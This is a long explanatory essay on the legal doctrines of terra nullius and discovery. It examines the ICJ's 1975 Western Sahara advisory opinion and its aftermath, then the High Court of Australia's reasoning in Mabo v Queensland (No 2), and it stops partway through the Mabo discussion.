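# The rejection of terra nullius and the doctrine of discovery, and how much it restored

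## What terra nullius and the doctrine of discovery were

Terra nullius and the doctrine of discovery are legal ideas that European states relied on when they took over land in the Americas, Africa, Australia and the Pacific. Terra nullius is Latin for land belonging to no one. A state could acquire such land by occupying it, and European lawyers came to count some inhabited countries as terra nullius. Under the doctrine of discovery, the first European state to find a land gained rights in it against other European states and, in some legal systems, against the people who lived there. Between 1975 and 2023, the International Court of Justice, Australia's highest court, the United Nations General Assembly and the Vatican each rejected some part of these ideas. By then, the people who had lost the land had been without it for roughly a century, and for far longer in much of the Americas.

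Jurists began using the phrase "terra nullius" only towards the end of the nineteenth century, and whether Australian courts ever relied on it by name is disputed. The argument behind it is older and comes from Roman law, under which a thing that belonged to nobody, such as a wild animal, became the property of whoever took it first. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond “terra nullius”*, calls this principle, extended to whole countries, the most important justification for modern European empires. Europeans applied this principle to inhabited lands by maintaining that the peoples they met lacked property, sovereignty, or both.

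### How a state acquired territory

Sovereignty is supreme authority to govern a territory. *Territory, Acquisition* (Kohen and Hébié, 2021) lists the five ways of gaining it that international lawyers traditionally recognised: cession, occupation, conquest, prescription and accretion. Prescription means long possession of territory that belonged to another state, and lawyers still argue over whether it exists. Accretion covers land that nature adds, for example by silting. The judges in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia case that brought native title into Australian law, needed only cession, occupation and conquest.

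Cession is a transfer of territory by agreement, usually a treaty. Conquest is taking territory by force, which once gave valid title but no longer does. Occupation, in the technical sense, means peacefully acquiring territory that has no sovereign, not military occupation.

Cession and conquest both require an earlier holder, who either agrees to give up the territory or loses it in war. A title by cession is therefore "derivative", meaning that it carries only the rights the giver had. Kohen and Hébié illustrate this with an arbitration over the island of Palmas, which the United States claimed through a treaty with Spain. The arbitrator, Max Huber, held that Spain could not transfer more rights than it possessed. Occupation is an "original" title, which doesn't depend on an earlier one and is possible only where none exists. If a people already holds the country, landing a party and raising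 a flag is not occupation in the legal sense, and the state must either make an agreement or fight. How lawyers classified a place mattered so much because occupation was the only one of the three methods that needed neither the inhabitants' consent nor a war against them.

The classification also determined whose law applied afterwards. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that in a conquered or ceded country the existing laws stayed in force until the king changed them, except for laws "against the law of God". In an uninhabited country, he held, English settlers brought English law with them because there was no other law there. So a court that classed an inhabited country as uninhabited treated the people's own law, and every right to land under it, as if it had never existed.

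### How inhabited land came to count as nobody's

According to Justice Gerard Brennan's leading judgment for the High Court of Australia, most of the countries that European navigators found were inhabited, but European states still applied the rules for terra nullius to them if they judged that the inhabitants did not form a society permanently united for political action. The justifications changed over the centuries, and lawyers often mixed them.

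The earliest justification was religious. From medieval times, European writers treated the benefits of Christianity and European civilisation as reason enough to take over the government of non-Christian peoples. This argument did not depend on the land being empty.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel made a more elaborate argument, from cultivation, in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758). He argued that the earth belongs to mankind in general and exists to feed it, and that once the human race had multiplied, wild produce was no longer enough and people had to settle and farm. He estimated that the globe could not have supported a tenth of its population if every nation had insisted on living by hunting, fishing and wild fruits. He inferred that nations had a duty to cultivate the land, and that none could therefore keep to itself more than it needed, or more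 than it could settle and cultivate. In his view, peoples who wandered over immense regions had no "true and legal possession" of the whole, and Europeans who were short of land at home could lawfully take the part for which the inhabitants had no particular need. Brennan credited Vattel with being the first to make this argument, at the end of the eighteenth century. That seems too late, since the book dates from 1758 and John Locke had tied ownership of land to labour some seventy years before that.

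Colonists took more land than Vattel's argument justified. He defended taking only "some part" of a vast country and confining its inhabitants within narrower limits. He also praised the Puritans of New England and William Penn for buying their land from the Indians, even though the Puritans already held a royal charter. His argument also depended on how a given people actually lived. The Meriam people of the Murray Islands, between Australia and New Guinea, were devoted gardeners, and the High Court of Australia doubted that the cultivation argument could have applied to their islands even if one accepted it.

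By the late nineteenth century British judges were relying on a third test, a people's degree of political and social organisation. If a people had no ruler or law that a European could recognise, there was no sovereign to sign a treaty or to defeat, so occupation was the only category left. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889) the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British colonies, described New South Wales at the time of its annexation as a tract "without settled inhabitants or settled law". In a 1919 case about Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the same court wrote of tribes "so low in the scale of social organization" that their ideas of rights could not be matched with those of civilised society. The judges also wrote that preserving the inhabitants' rights was "fatally inconsistent with white settlement of the country", which had been the object of the enterprise.

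The obvious defect in this test is that the people who ranked others on the scale gained from ranking them low. At least the general problem was visible at the time, before the later rejections. Blackstone thought that settling empty countries kept within the law of nature, but he asked whether the same could be true of seizing inhabited ones and driving out or massacring their people because they differed in religion, customs or colour.

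### Discovery

The doctrine of discovery concerned which European state could have the land. The Library of Congress's *Doctrine of Discovery, Until Otherwise* traces it to three papal bulls (formal decrees of a pope): *Dum Diversas* of 1452, *Romanus Pontifex* of 1455 and *Inter Caetera* of 1493. Vattel printed an extract from the last of them as a curiosity. In it Pope Alexander VI gave the Spanish monarchs all islands and mainlands, found or yet to be found, beyond a line a hundred leagues west of the Azores. He forbade everyone else, including emperors and kings, to go there without Spain's permission, even to trade, on pain of excommunication. He excepted only lands that another Christian prince already held. An earlier bull had given Portugal sovereignty over Guinea and the power to subdue its peoples.

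The papal division did not last. Vattel mocked Alexander for giving away what the American nations possessed, and reported that navigators paid as little attention to his decree as to monuments that earlier visitors had left on a beach. European states instead came to respect one another's claims of discovery if real possession soon followed.

Such a rule can weaken the inhabitants' position even if it leaves their rights unchanged, since they were not party to it. If France agrees to stay away from a coast that Britain has found, the people there have only one possible European buyer and treaty partner. The colonising state's courts can then go a short step further and treat the exclusive right to acquire the land as title to it, leaving the inhabitants with a lesser right of occupancy. The United States Supreme Court did this in *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823). The Vatican's 2023 statement,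 quoted by the Library of Congress, describes discovery in this later form, as an exclusive right to extinguish the title or possession of indigenous peoples "either by purchase or conquest".

Discovery and terra nullius served the same purpose and are often conflated, but they could leave the inhabitants with different rights. American courts used discovery to reduce Indian land rights to a right of occupancy, while Australian courts treated the inhabitants as having no rights in land at all. In 1985 the Australian judge William Deane complained that his country's common law had not retreated from injustice as far as American law had by 1823. A court can therefore reject terra nullius completely and leave discovery in force.

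### Sovereignty and ownership

Most of the later rejections concern ownership of land and do not affect sovereignty. Different states can hold the two. In the Mundat Forest, one of the examples that Kohen and Hébié give, Germany is sovereign and France owns the land. A change of sovereignty also generally does not affect private property, so a farmer normally still owns the farm after a border moves across it.

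Vattel also drew this distinction, calling the right to command "empire" and the right to use the land "domain". He held that a nation gains both at once when it settles a country that has no prior owner. Colonial courts applied this rule, which is sensible enough for an empty island, to inhabited countries, reasoning that the Crown must own everything because there was no other owner. Brennan, for the High Court of Australia, rejected this inference. He reasoned that ownership had followed sovereignty only on the assumption that nobody occupied the land, and that without this assumption the Crown could govern the whole country without owning all of it. He left the Crown's sovereignty in place because, under the rule he applied, a state's own courts cannot question its acquisition of territory.

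On this view, the Crown held radical title over all the land. The idea is feudal. In English legal theory, everyone who holds land holds it from the monarch, directly or through someone else, so there has to be an underlying title from which all other holdings derive. Radical title allows the Crown to grant land, but it need not include any right to live on the land, farm it or keep others off it.

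Native title means rights in land that come from a people's own laws and customs and that the state's courts recognise. Canadians call it Aboriginal title, and Americans call it Indian title. Because the rights originate outside the common law, their content varies from people to people.

Native title can also end, which lawyers call extinguishment. Brennan (1992), in *Sovereignty and Extinguishment in Mabo*, set out the Australian rules in nine propositions. Suppose a clan holds land under its own law when Britain annexes the territory. The Crown gains radical title, and the clan's rights continue, but the Crown can now override them. If the Crown licenses someone to prospect for minerals there, the clan's rights may well survive. Granting the land to a settler in freehold (also called fee simple, the fullest form of private ownership) ends them, as does using it for a railway or a post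 office. The rights also lapse if the clan stops acknowledging its laws and so loses its connection with the land. When native title ends on land the Crown has not granted to anyone, the Crown becomes full owner.

Courts can recognise native title only over land that the Crown had not already granted away or built on. The longer and more densely an area has been settled, the less land is left for people who bring their claims late. Canadian and American law differ from Australian law on who may extinguish title, how they may do it, and whether they must pay compensation.

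### What a rejection can give back

Four things can return to a people whose land was taken, and a tally of any rejection has to count them separately.

- **Land.** The area matters, and so does the kind of right. Freehold over a valley is worth more than a right to camp and hunt there alongside someone else's cattle. Only the return of the thing itself is restitution.
- **Governing authority.** A people may own its land outright and still have no power to make or enforce law on it.
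- **Money.** This is payment for what the state cannot or will not return.
- **The power to refuse.** When a company next wants a mine or a pipeline, the people may have a right to stop it, or only a right to be heard first. The strong version goes by the name of free, prior and informed consent: agreement that a government seeks before it decides, without pressure and with full information.

A people can get one of these and none of the others. Money in particular often stands in for land.

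The effect of rejecting a doctrine also depends on the grounds. A body can find the doctrine historically untrue, condemn it as unjust, or hold that it is no longer law, but only the last directly changes anyone's legal rights. The 1971 Australian case *Milirrpum v Nabalco* shows that a finding of fact may not be enough. Justice Richard Blackburn heard evidence about Aboriginal society in the Northern Territory and concluded that if any system deserved the name "a government of laws, and not of men", it was this one. That contradicted the Privy Council's description of a country without settled law. But he held that a colony's class was a question of law, which he had no power to reopen, and the Aboriginal claimants lost.

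Moral condemnation has the same weakness when it comes from a body with no authority over land titles, such as a church. It can still shift opinion, and judges sometimes follow. In *Mabo*, Brennan used all three grounds. He called the basis of the old theory "false in fact", described the doctrine as unjust and discriminatory, and overruled the cases that had applied it. Only the overruling changed the law, and its effect was limited to Australia and to native title that had not already been extinguished.

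## The International Court of Justice on Western Sahara, 1975

In 1975, seventeen years before *Mabo*, all sixteen judges of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, agreed that Western Sahara had not been terra nullius when Spain began colonising it in 1884. Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast between Morocco and Mauritania. The court gave its view in an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question from a UN body, and Justice Brennan later drew on it in *Mabo*. The people of the territory, the Sahrawi, got no land back. Morocco moved in as Spain left, and it still controls most of the territory.

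### Why the General Assembly asked

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared in resolution 1514 that colonial peoples have a right to self-determination, meaning they may decide their own political status. From 1965 it passed several resolutions on Spanish Sahara, and by 1974 Spain was planning a referendum there. Morocco claimed that the territory had been part of its kingdom before Spain came, and Mauritania claimed the south. A Sahrawi vote for independence would have defeated both claims.

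In September 1974 Morocco invited Spain to take the dispute to the Court jointly, and Spain refused. In December the General Assembly urged Spain to postpone the referendum and sent the Court two questions (International Court of Justice, 1975, *Western Sahara*). Question I was whether the territory had been "belonging to no one (terra nullius)" at the time of Spanish colonisation. If it had not, Question II was what its legal ties had been with Morocco and with the "Mauritanian entity", a phrase diplomats had adopted because no Mauritanian state existed in 1884.

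The wording of the questions favoured the two claimants, Morocco and Mauritania, because it implied that the land had belonged to one or both of them if it was not terra nullius. Neither question mentions the Sahrawi. Judge Ignacio-Pinto called the questions "loaded" for this reason and thought the Court should have declined to answer. Judge Gros agreed about Question I.

Spain also objected, arguing, according to the Court's summary of the case, that the request was a way around its refusal to litigate and that the answers would have no practical effect because the UN had already decided on a referendum. The judges replied that the General Assembly wanted advice for its own work and was not asking them to settle a dispute between states. They voted 13 to 3 to answer Question I and 14 to 2 to answer Question II.

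### The answer on terra nullius

The reasoning on Question I takes up only five paragraphs, numbered 79 to 83.

The judges started from the law in force in 1884, when Spain proclaimed a protectorate over the Rio de Oro, the southern part of the territory. Courts normally judge an old acquisition by the law of its own day, a rule Max Huber laid down in the Palmas arbitration. In 1884 terra nullius was a technical term in the law of occupation, so Western Sahara counted as terra nullius only if it could have been acquired by occupation at that time.

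In paragraph 80 the judges looked at what states had done. They conceded that legal writers disagreed, but found that states of the period had not treated territory as terra nullius if its inhabitants were "tribes or peoples having a social and political organization". States had generally acquired such territory through agreements with local rulers. European officials sometimes called this "occupation", but the judges took the word as a loose term for any gain of territory. A title based on a ruler's agreement was derivative.

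The judges found that the peoples of Western Sahara were nomadic but lived in organised tribes under chiefs who could represent them, and that Spain had dealt with them as such. In a royal order of 26 December 1884, the Spanish king took the Rio de Oro under his protection, citing documents that the "independent tribes" of the coast had signed with the agent of a Spanish society of Africanists. When Spain later negotiated with France over the northern part, the Sakiet El Hamra, it did not claim to have found ownerless land there either. The judges therefore unanimously answered no to Question I.

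The judges found that Western Sahara was not terra nullius because the tribes living there were socially and politically organised. Morocco had argued that the land was not terra nullius because the tribes were subjects of its sultan, but the judges reached their conclusion without deciding whether Morocco or Mauritania had ever ruled them.

The opinion also contradicted Vattel's claim that peoples who wandered over a country had no true possession of it. The judges heard that the tribes shared the pastures, but that a permanent water-hole belonged in principle to the tribe that had opened it. Others could draw from it, subject to customs about who went first and how much they took. A sheikh held authority with the assent of an assembly of the tribe's leading members. Under Question II, the judges found that nomads of the region had held rights in the lands through which they migrated, and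 that these rights came only from their own usages and Koranic law. Common-law courts would call very similar rights native title.

### What the Court left standing

The judges applied the doctrine of terra nullius rather than rejecting it, and found that Western Sahara was not ownerless land when Spain colonized it. Occupation of such land remained a valid way to acquire territory, and in the five paragraphs the judges did not criticize anyone who had used it.

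Their test is also uncomfortably close to the one British judges had used against Aboriginal Australians. If the rule protects only peoples with a social and political organisation, someone has to decide which peoples have one. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), the Privy Council in effect decided that the inhabitants of New South Wales did not, and a lawyer could accept all of paragraph 80 and still defend that decision.

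In paragraph 82 the judges declined to rule on whether Spain's agreements with the chiefs were lawful, because they had not been asked to, though there were many reasons for doubt. By Spain's own account, a single tribe had signed the 1884 treaty with the explorer Bonelli. In 1886, at 'Ijil, several tribes signed a treaty ceding everything between the coast and the Adrar, a region now in Mauritania. The Court's vice-president, Fouad Ammoun (1975), pointed out in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Ammoun* that the men who signed the 'Ijil agreements for Spain were private persons without prior authority from the Spanish state. The finding that the land had not been terra nullius did Spain no harm, because Spain had always claimed to hold the territory through treaties with independent chiefs. But if those agreements were worthless, Spain's title was in serious doubt.

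Gros complained that the Court was conducting a "sterile exercise" because no state had ever relied on terra nullius in Western Sahara. He still voted for the unanimous answer, partly because the rules did not let him abstain and partly because he thought the tribes had exercised real authority over the territory.

Ammoun wanted the Court to go much further. He wrote that terra nullius, which states had used in every period to justify conquest and colonisation, "stands condemned". He took his history of the concept from Mohammed Bedjaoui, who spoke for Algeria. In Bedjaoui's account, the Romans held that any land that was not Roman belonged to nobody. The same rule applied in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to land without a Christian sovereign, and in the nineteenth to land outside a so-called civilised state. Ammoun took the idea that sovereignty rests on an ancestral tie between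 people and the land where they were born from Zaire's representative, Bayona-Ba-Meya. It follows that no inhabited land can be terra nullius, and that nobody has to rank the inhabitants to decide whether it is.

Ammoun's rule is better than the Court's, but it was one judge's opinion and bound no one. He thought that Morocco's ties to the territory amounted to sovereignty and that the Sahrawi and the Moroccans were one nation, so he was not arguing for Sahrawi independence. He held that a shared struggle against the colonisers showed a people's will better than a referendum could. He suspected Spain's motives for wanting a referendum, and cited a 1957 memorandum in which Spain had asked for special economic privileges after leaving. He also cited Vattel as having confined terra nullius to empty land, but did not mention that Vattel defended taking land from peoples who did not farm it.

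### Was the Court right about the nineteenth century?

Ammoun's account of the history conflicts with paragraph 80. At the Berlin Conference, European states agreed rules in 1885 for new claims on the African coast. Ammoun wrote that the powers there regarded sub-Saharan Africa as an immense terra nullius for the first taker. He also cited the Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore, who defined the term to include inhabited lands whose people were backward by the standards of European public law.

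Later scholarship supports part of this. Fitzmaurice has traced the related phrase *territorium nullius* through lawyers' debates around the Berlin Conference, which were far from settled. In 1888 the German jurist Ferdinand von Martitz proposed to the Institute of International Law, a learned society, that territorium nullius be defined as any region outside the rule or protection of a recognised state, whether or not anyone lived there. The Institute did not adopt his definition, but a respected lawyer could propose it four years after Spain's royal order.

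In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that nineteenth-century jurists put non-European peoples outside the society of states and denied them full sovereignty, yet credited their chiefs with enough legal capacity to sign away territory. If he is right, such treaties are poor evidence that European governments respected the peoples whose chiefs signed them.

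The Court can fairly answer jurists such as Fiore and Martitz that paragraph 80 concerns the conduct of states rather than the opinions of writers. M. F. Lindley, a British lawyer who surveyed the acquisitions in 1926, also found that the powers in Africa had mostly sought agreements with local rulers. Anghie's argument is compatible with the Court's conclusion, which depended only on the kind of title that states claimed. Whatever a government privately thought of a chief, it admitted that he had something to cede when it used his signature as proof of title.

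The Court's account seems right for Western Sahara, but it is too simple as a description of the whole colonial world. Five years after Spain's royal order, the Privy Council wrote of New South Wales as a country without settled inhabitants. Its judgment does not refute paragraph 80, because it was applying British law to a colony founded in 1788. But it shows that a great power's highest colonial court was still willing to use the idea in the period the Court described.

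### Who had held the territory

Question II took up most of the opinion. The judges put the burden of proof on Morocco and Mauritania, since the question arose from their claims.

Morocco claimed to have possessed the territory since time immemorial, citing events as far back as the Arab conquest of the seventh century. It compared its case with that of Denmark, which had won the whole of Greenland before an earlier international court on modest evidence of Danish activity there. The judges rejected the comparison because Western Sahara, though sparsely populated, had organised tribes that constantly moved across it and often fought one another. The judges therefore wanted direct evidence that the sultan had exercised authority there around 1884, but they found little. Almost all of his decrees about local governors concerned places inside present-day Morocco. There was no convincing proof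 that he had taxed the territory, and his expeditions of 1882 and 1886 had stopped short of it.

Some of Morocco's better evidence came from shipwrecks. In 1863 tribesmen captured nine sailors from a Spanish vessel, the *Esmeralda*, on the Saharan coast. Spain invoked an 1861 treaty and asked the sultan to use his powers to free them. Morocco argued that this request recognised his rule over the coast. The judges inferred only that the sultan had enough influence over some nomads, through chiefs further north, to negotiate a ransom.

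The Court concluded by 14 votes to 2 that only some of the tribes had owed allegiance to the sultan of Morocco. The evidence pointed to nomadic sections of the Tekna, a confederation whose chiefs lived in southern Morocco. The Regheibat, a prominent tribe of the territory, were independent. Judge Ammoun thought the finding did not go far enough, because the sultan personified the Moroccan state and allegiance to him was therefore allegiance to the state. Judge Gros objected even to this limited finding, arguing that allegiance is a formal and public obligation and that the Court could not say which tribes had owed it or for how long.

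Mauritania accepted that it had not been a state in 1884, but described a people who shared a language, a religion and a way of life. The judges found that its emirates and tribes lacked even minimal common institutions, and so were not a legal entity that could hold sovereignty. By 15 votes to 1, they still found legal ties with Western Sahara, because nomads had wells, pastures and burial grounds on both sides of the later colonial border.

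None of these ties amounted to territorial sovereignty. In paragraph 162 the judges therefore concluded that nothing they had found affected self-determination through the "free and genuine expression of the will" of the territory's peoples. Judge Nagendra Singh explained the reasoning in a separate declaration. He wrote that Spain had not broken up an existing state, so there was no state to restore, and neither neighbour could take the territory without consulting its people. In his view, the old ties might at most suggest which options to offer voters.

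The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan institute, objects in *On Additional Issues in the Western Sahara Advisory Opinion* (2021) that the Assembly had asked only about terra nullius and legal ties, and that the judges themselves brought in self-determination and territorial sovereignty. The objection is not very persuasive, because the Assembly had reaffirmed the right to self-determination in the resolution requesting the opinion, and Morocco had presented its claim to the Court as one of sovereignty.

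### What happened to the Sahrawi

The judges delivered their opinion on 16 October 1975. King Hassan II of Morocco presented the finding on allegiance as a victory and announced a march into the territory the same day. On 6 November some 350,000 unarmed Moroccans, by the usual count, began what became known as the Green March. The UN Security Council deplored it and called on Morocco to withdraw. On 14 November Spain signed the Madrid Accords with Morocco and Mauritania, on which the Sahrawi had no vote. Under the accords, Spain transferred the administration to the two claimants before leaving in 1976, as Xinhua recounts in *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026).

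The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought both new rulers, Morocco and Mauritania. Mauritania gave up its claim in August 1979, and Morocco took over its share. The war with Morocco lasted until a ceasefire in 1991. The UN then sent a mission, MINURSO, to monitor the truce and organise a vote between independence and integration with Morocco. The vote has never taken place, because the parties could not agree on who was eligible, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Many Sahrawi had fled the fighting, and the British ambassador to the UN spoke of generations who have been born and lived in refugee camps (Newsroom America, *UK Urges Security Council to Salvage Western Sahara Mission*, 2026).

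The Sahrawi had more success in European courts. In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for Polisario against two 2019 trade agreements, on farm produce and fishing, that the EU had made with Morocco and applied to Western Sahara. The judges held that the EU had needed the consent of the people of Western Sahara, many of whom live outside the territory. Consulting its current residents, a large share of them Moroccan settlers, was not enough. But the judges left the farm agreement in force for another year, and they allowed the EU to presume consent in future if an agreement put no obligations on the Sahrawi and gave them a substantial, verifiable share of the benefit.

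The Security Council was meanwhile moving towards Morocco's position. In 2007 Morocco had proposed autonomy for the territory under Moroccan sovereignty. On 31 October 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2797, which renewed MINURSO for a year and called for negotiations "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal". *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (United Nations, 2025) reports that China, Pakistan and Russia abstained and that Algeria, Polisario's main backer, did not take part in the vote. The Council still wanted a solution that "provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara". It is hard to see how that fits with talks based on a proposal that already assumes Moroccan sovereignty, the main issue in dispute.

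A year later the Council failed to agree. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed making the Moroccan plan the only basis for negotiations and dropping "referendum" from the mission's name. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia's own draft, a plain one-year extension, got three votes. As La Nouvelle Tribune explains in *les projets rivaux de la Russie et des États-Unis bloqués à l'ONU* (2026), it needed nine, so the American vote against it was not a second veto, although some news reports described it as one.

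The mandate lapsed the next day and the mission began to wind down. allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as insisting that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the right to self-determination. But Morocco's Royal Office, in a statement quoted in KBC's *Morocco welcomes historic turning point for Moroccan Sahara* (2026), welcomed a decisive step towards closing the file at the UN and declared the political process suspended.

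### What came back

The people of Western Sahara recovered no land through the Court. Spain gave up the territory to other states. Polisario holds a thin strip of desert in the east, which it won and kept by fighting.

The Sahrawi have little governing authority. Polisario proclaimed a Sahrawi republic in 1976 and runs the refugee camps in Algeria, while Morocco administers the towns, the coast and most of the interior. Morocco's autonomy plan would give the territory some self-government under Moroccan sovereignty. The court was not asked about compensation, and neither Spain nor Morocco has agreed a settlement with the Sahrawi for their losses.

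The Sahrawi have gained some power to refuse, which comes from the right to self-determination rather than from the finding on terra nullius. The General Assembly had recognised that right before the case began, and the judges protected it in paragraph 162. The Sahrawi were unusually well placed to use it, because Spain was leaving and had agreed to a referendum, and the judges had rejected both rival claims to sovereignty before Spain withdrew. But Morocco had an army next door, and neither the Court nor the Security Council made it leave the territory. Courts in Europe and South Africa have since given the need for Sahrawi consent some practical effect, though their rulings do not bind Morocco. In 2017 the South African High Court detained a ship's cargo of phosphate that had left Western Sahara without Sahrawi consent, and in 2018 it declared the Sahrawi republic the owner.

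## Mabo v Queensland, 1992: what the High Court of Australia rejected and what it kept

The International Court of Justice could only give advice about Western Sahara, but the High Court of Australia could change its country's land law, and did so on 3 June 1992 in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*. Six of the seven judges held that British annexation had not ended the Meriam people's rights to their land in the Murray Islands, and that the same rule applied throughout Australia. But they did not overturn British sovereignty or existing land titles, and governments had already disposed of most of the country's land.

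### The law before *Mabo*

The leading authority was *Attorney-General v Brown* (1847). The Crown had granted land in New South Wales but kept the coal for itself. Brown mined it anyway, and his lawyers argued that the Crown had never owned the colony's land and so had nothing to keep back. English lawyers supposed that the king had once owned all the land in England and handed it out. Chief Justice Alfred Stephen agreed that this was generally a fiction, but held that the Crown really did own the waste lands in a newly discovered country settled by British subjects, because they had "no other proprietor". He concluded that the Crown had owned the waste lands of New South Wales since 1788.

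In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), a dispute over a clause in an 1823 land grant, the Privy Council described New South Wales as a country without settled inhabitants or settled law. In their joint judgment in *Mabo*, Justices William Deane and Mary Gaudron pointed out that the judges in *Brown*, *Cooper* and two later cases had done little more than assert their view of the colony. Nobody seems to have argued the Aboriginal side. Deane and Gaudron still thought the cases were formidable authority, because judges who give almost no reasons for a proposition usually think it obvious.

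Before *Mabo*, the only reported Australian decision on an Aboriginal claim to particular tribal land was *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), in which Aboriginal groups in the Northern Territory sued a mining company and the federal government. Justice Blackburn admired their legal system but ruled against them. He held that they had not proved that their ancestors had the same links with the same land in 1788, that native title could exist in a settled colony only under a statute, and that their relationship to the land was not a right of property. They did not appeal, and the High Court had still not settled the question when the Meriam went to court eleven years later.

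### How the claim survived

Five Meriam people began the claim on 20 May 1982. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Australia* (1992) lists them as Eddie Koiki Mabo, James Rice, Celuia Mapo Salee, and Sam and David Passi. They came from Mer, the largest of three islands that together cover about nine square kilometres.

The Queensland parliament responded with the Queensland Coast Islands Declaratory Act 1985, which declared that the islands had belonged to the Crown since their annexation in 1879, "freed from all other rights", and that the state owed nobody compensation. If the Act was valid, the claim would fail whatever the Meriam could prove about their past.

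The Meriam argued that Queensland's 1985 Act conflicted with a federal law, the Racial Discrimination Act 1975. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides inconsistent state law. Section 10 of the federal Act provides that if a law leaves people of one race with less of a right than other people have, they are entitled to enjoy that right equally. The High Court heard the argument in *Mabo (No 1)* in 1988, before anyone had proved that the Meriam had any rights, so the judges assumed that they did. On that assumption, Queensland had abolished only the Meriam people's property. Four judges held that this denied the Meriam equal enjoyment of the right to own and inherit property, and that the 1985 Act was therefore ineffective against their native title. Three dissented, two of them because they thought it too early to decide.

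Queensland had also challenged the Racial Discrimination Act, but the High Court upheld it by four votes to three in *Koowarta v Bjelke-Petersen*, nine days before the Meriam filed their claim. Without that Act, Queensland could have abolished the islanders' rights by ordinary legislation, as Justice Brennan accepted in 1992.

The High Court had sent the questions of fact to the Supreme Court of Queensland, where Justice Martin Moynihan heard evidence about life on Mer. The islanders lived in villages along the shore and gardened the higher ground, marking their plots with particular trees and mounds of rock. In 1882 a colonial official, Captain Pennefather, reported that the islanders refused to sell their land at any price. Four years later another official thought every acre probably had an owner, and that the government should compensate anyone it disturbed. The government reserved the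 islands for their inhabitants, removed trespassers when the islanders asked, and let a local court settle land disputes. Moynihan was less sure that the islanders had anything like a system of land law. He thought the outcome of disputes often depended on social harmony, or on a man's ability to impose his will.

Mabo was a very strong test case because the Meriam were gardeners with fixed plots. The danger was that the judges could rule for them on that ground alone and leave Justice Blackburn's ruling against native title in place for Aboriginal people on the mainland.

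### Brennan's argument

Brennan wrote the leading judgment, which Chief Justice Anthony Mason and Justice Michael McHugh adopted. He refused to decide the case on the basis that the islanders were gardeners. He thought the High Court could either apply the old cases and ask whether the Meriam ranked higher in "the scale of social organization" than mainland Aboriginal people, or overrule those cases. In his view, ranking the two peoples would itself be racial discrimination, so he treated Queensland's argument as one about every settled colony.

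Queensland argued that the Crown acquired sovereignty over the islands on 1 August 1879, and that English common law, as applied in Queensland, then came into force there and made the Crown full owner of all the land. Anyone who wanted rights in the land needed a grant, and the Meriam had none. As Brennan pointed out, this argument meant that Queen Victoria had taken their land without their knowledge and that they had needed the Crown's consent to stay. Queensland's Solicitor-General did not contend that the colony's trespass law applied to them, but he conceded that if it did, officials could lawfully have driven them into the sea at any time since annexation.

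Brennan accepted most of the argument. A state's first acquisition of territory is an "act of state", which its own courts cannot review, though they can determine its consequences in domestic law. He also accepted that the common law arrived with British sovereignty and gave the Crown radical title. The Meriam had not disputed any of this.

Brennan rejected only the last step, from radical title to full ownership. Queensland needed some reason why a government that acquires a country should also own its land, and Brennan found several in the old cases. One was the feudal argument that everyone in England holds land from the king, so all colonial land must have started as his. Brennan answered that feudal theory makes the Crown lord over the people to whom it grants land, but does not affect rights that never came from a grant. After the conquest of Ireland, English judges had likewise held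 in the *Case of Tanistry* (1608) that inhabitants whom the king took under his protection and left in possession kept their land without a grant from him.

Other judges had called colonial land the "patrimony of the nation", which governments sold to pay for administration and immigration. Brennan replied that the power to sell land for the public benefit is political, and a government can have it without owning the land. A third group had relied on the royal prerogative, the Crown's inherent powers, but had never agreed whether the land belonged to the Crown of the whole Empire or of each colony. That question does not arise if the Crown had only radical title.

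This left Stephen's reason, that the land had no other proprietor. It plainly did, and judges had been able to hold otherwise only by supposing that some peoples were too primitive to own anything. Brennan held that Australian law could no longer contain such a rule.

Brennan drew on the Western Sahara opinion, quoting paragraph 80 and then Judge Ammoun's separate opinion. British judges had always tried to keep the common law in step with international law on how states acquire territory. Brennan reasoned that if international law no longer treated inhabited land as terra nullius, common-law rules built on that idea could hardly survive. He added that Australia had recently given individuals access to international remedies under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and that judges developing the common law should take account of the covenant's standards.

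The Western Sahara opinion supports Brennan less than he suggested, because the International Court had kept a test of social and political organisation, and only Ammoun had condemned the whole concept of terra nullius. But Brennan's conclusion doesn't depend on the Court or Ammoun, because he had already found the ranking of peoples false and unacceptable in Australian society.

Queensland also relied on several Indian cases in which the Privy Council had held that the inhabitants of a new British territory kept only the rights that the new sovereign chose to recognise. Brennan preferred another line of cases, many of them African, in which judges presumed that private property survives a change of sovereign. Under the Indian rule, he wrote, the Crown would own everybody's property until it acknowledged their rights, and the result would be chaos. Even the Privy Council judges who wrote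 contemptuously of African tribes in 1919 had presumed that a conqueror respects private property. So on the old view a people that Britain had defeated in war could keep its land, while a people it had never formally fought lost all of its land, and Brennan gave both the same protection.

He then had to explain how most Aboriginal people had lost their land. He answered that governments had taken it parcel by parcel over two centuries, by granting it to settlers or using it themselves. Native title still existed where governments had not yet done this and the people had kept up their laws and their connection with the land.

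### The skeleton of principle

Brennan claimed only a limited power to bring the law up to date. He wrote that judges could not adopt even a just rule if it would "fracture the skeleton of principle" that gives Australian law its shape. Under his test, a judge first asks whether an old rule seriously offends contemporary values of justice and human rights, above all equality before the law. If it does, the judge asks whether the rule is an essential doctrine of the legal system, and whether overturning it would cause disturbance out of proportion to the benefit. The Privy Council's old decisions did not bind the court, because Australian law had been free of British control since the Australia Act 1986.

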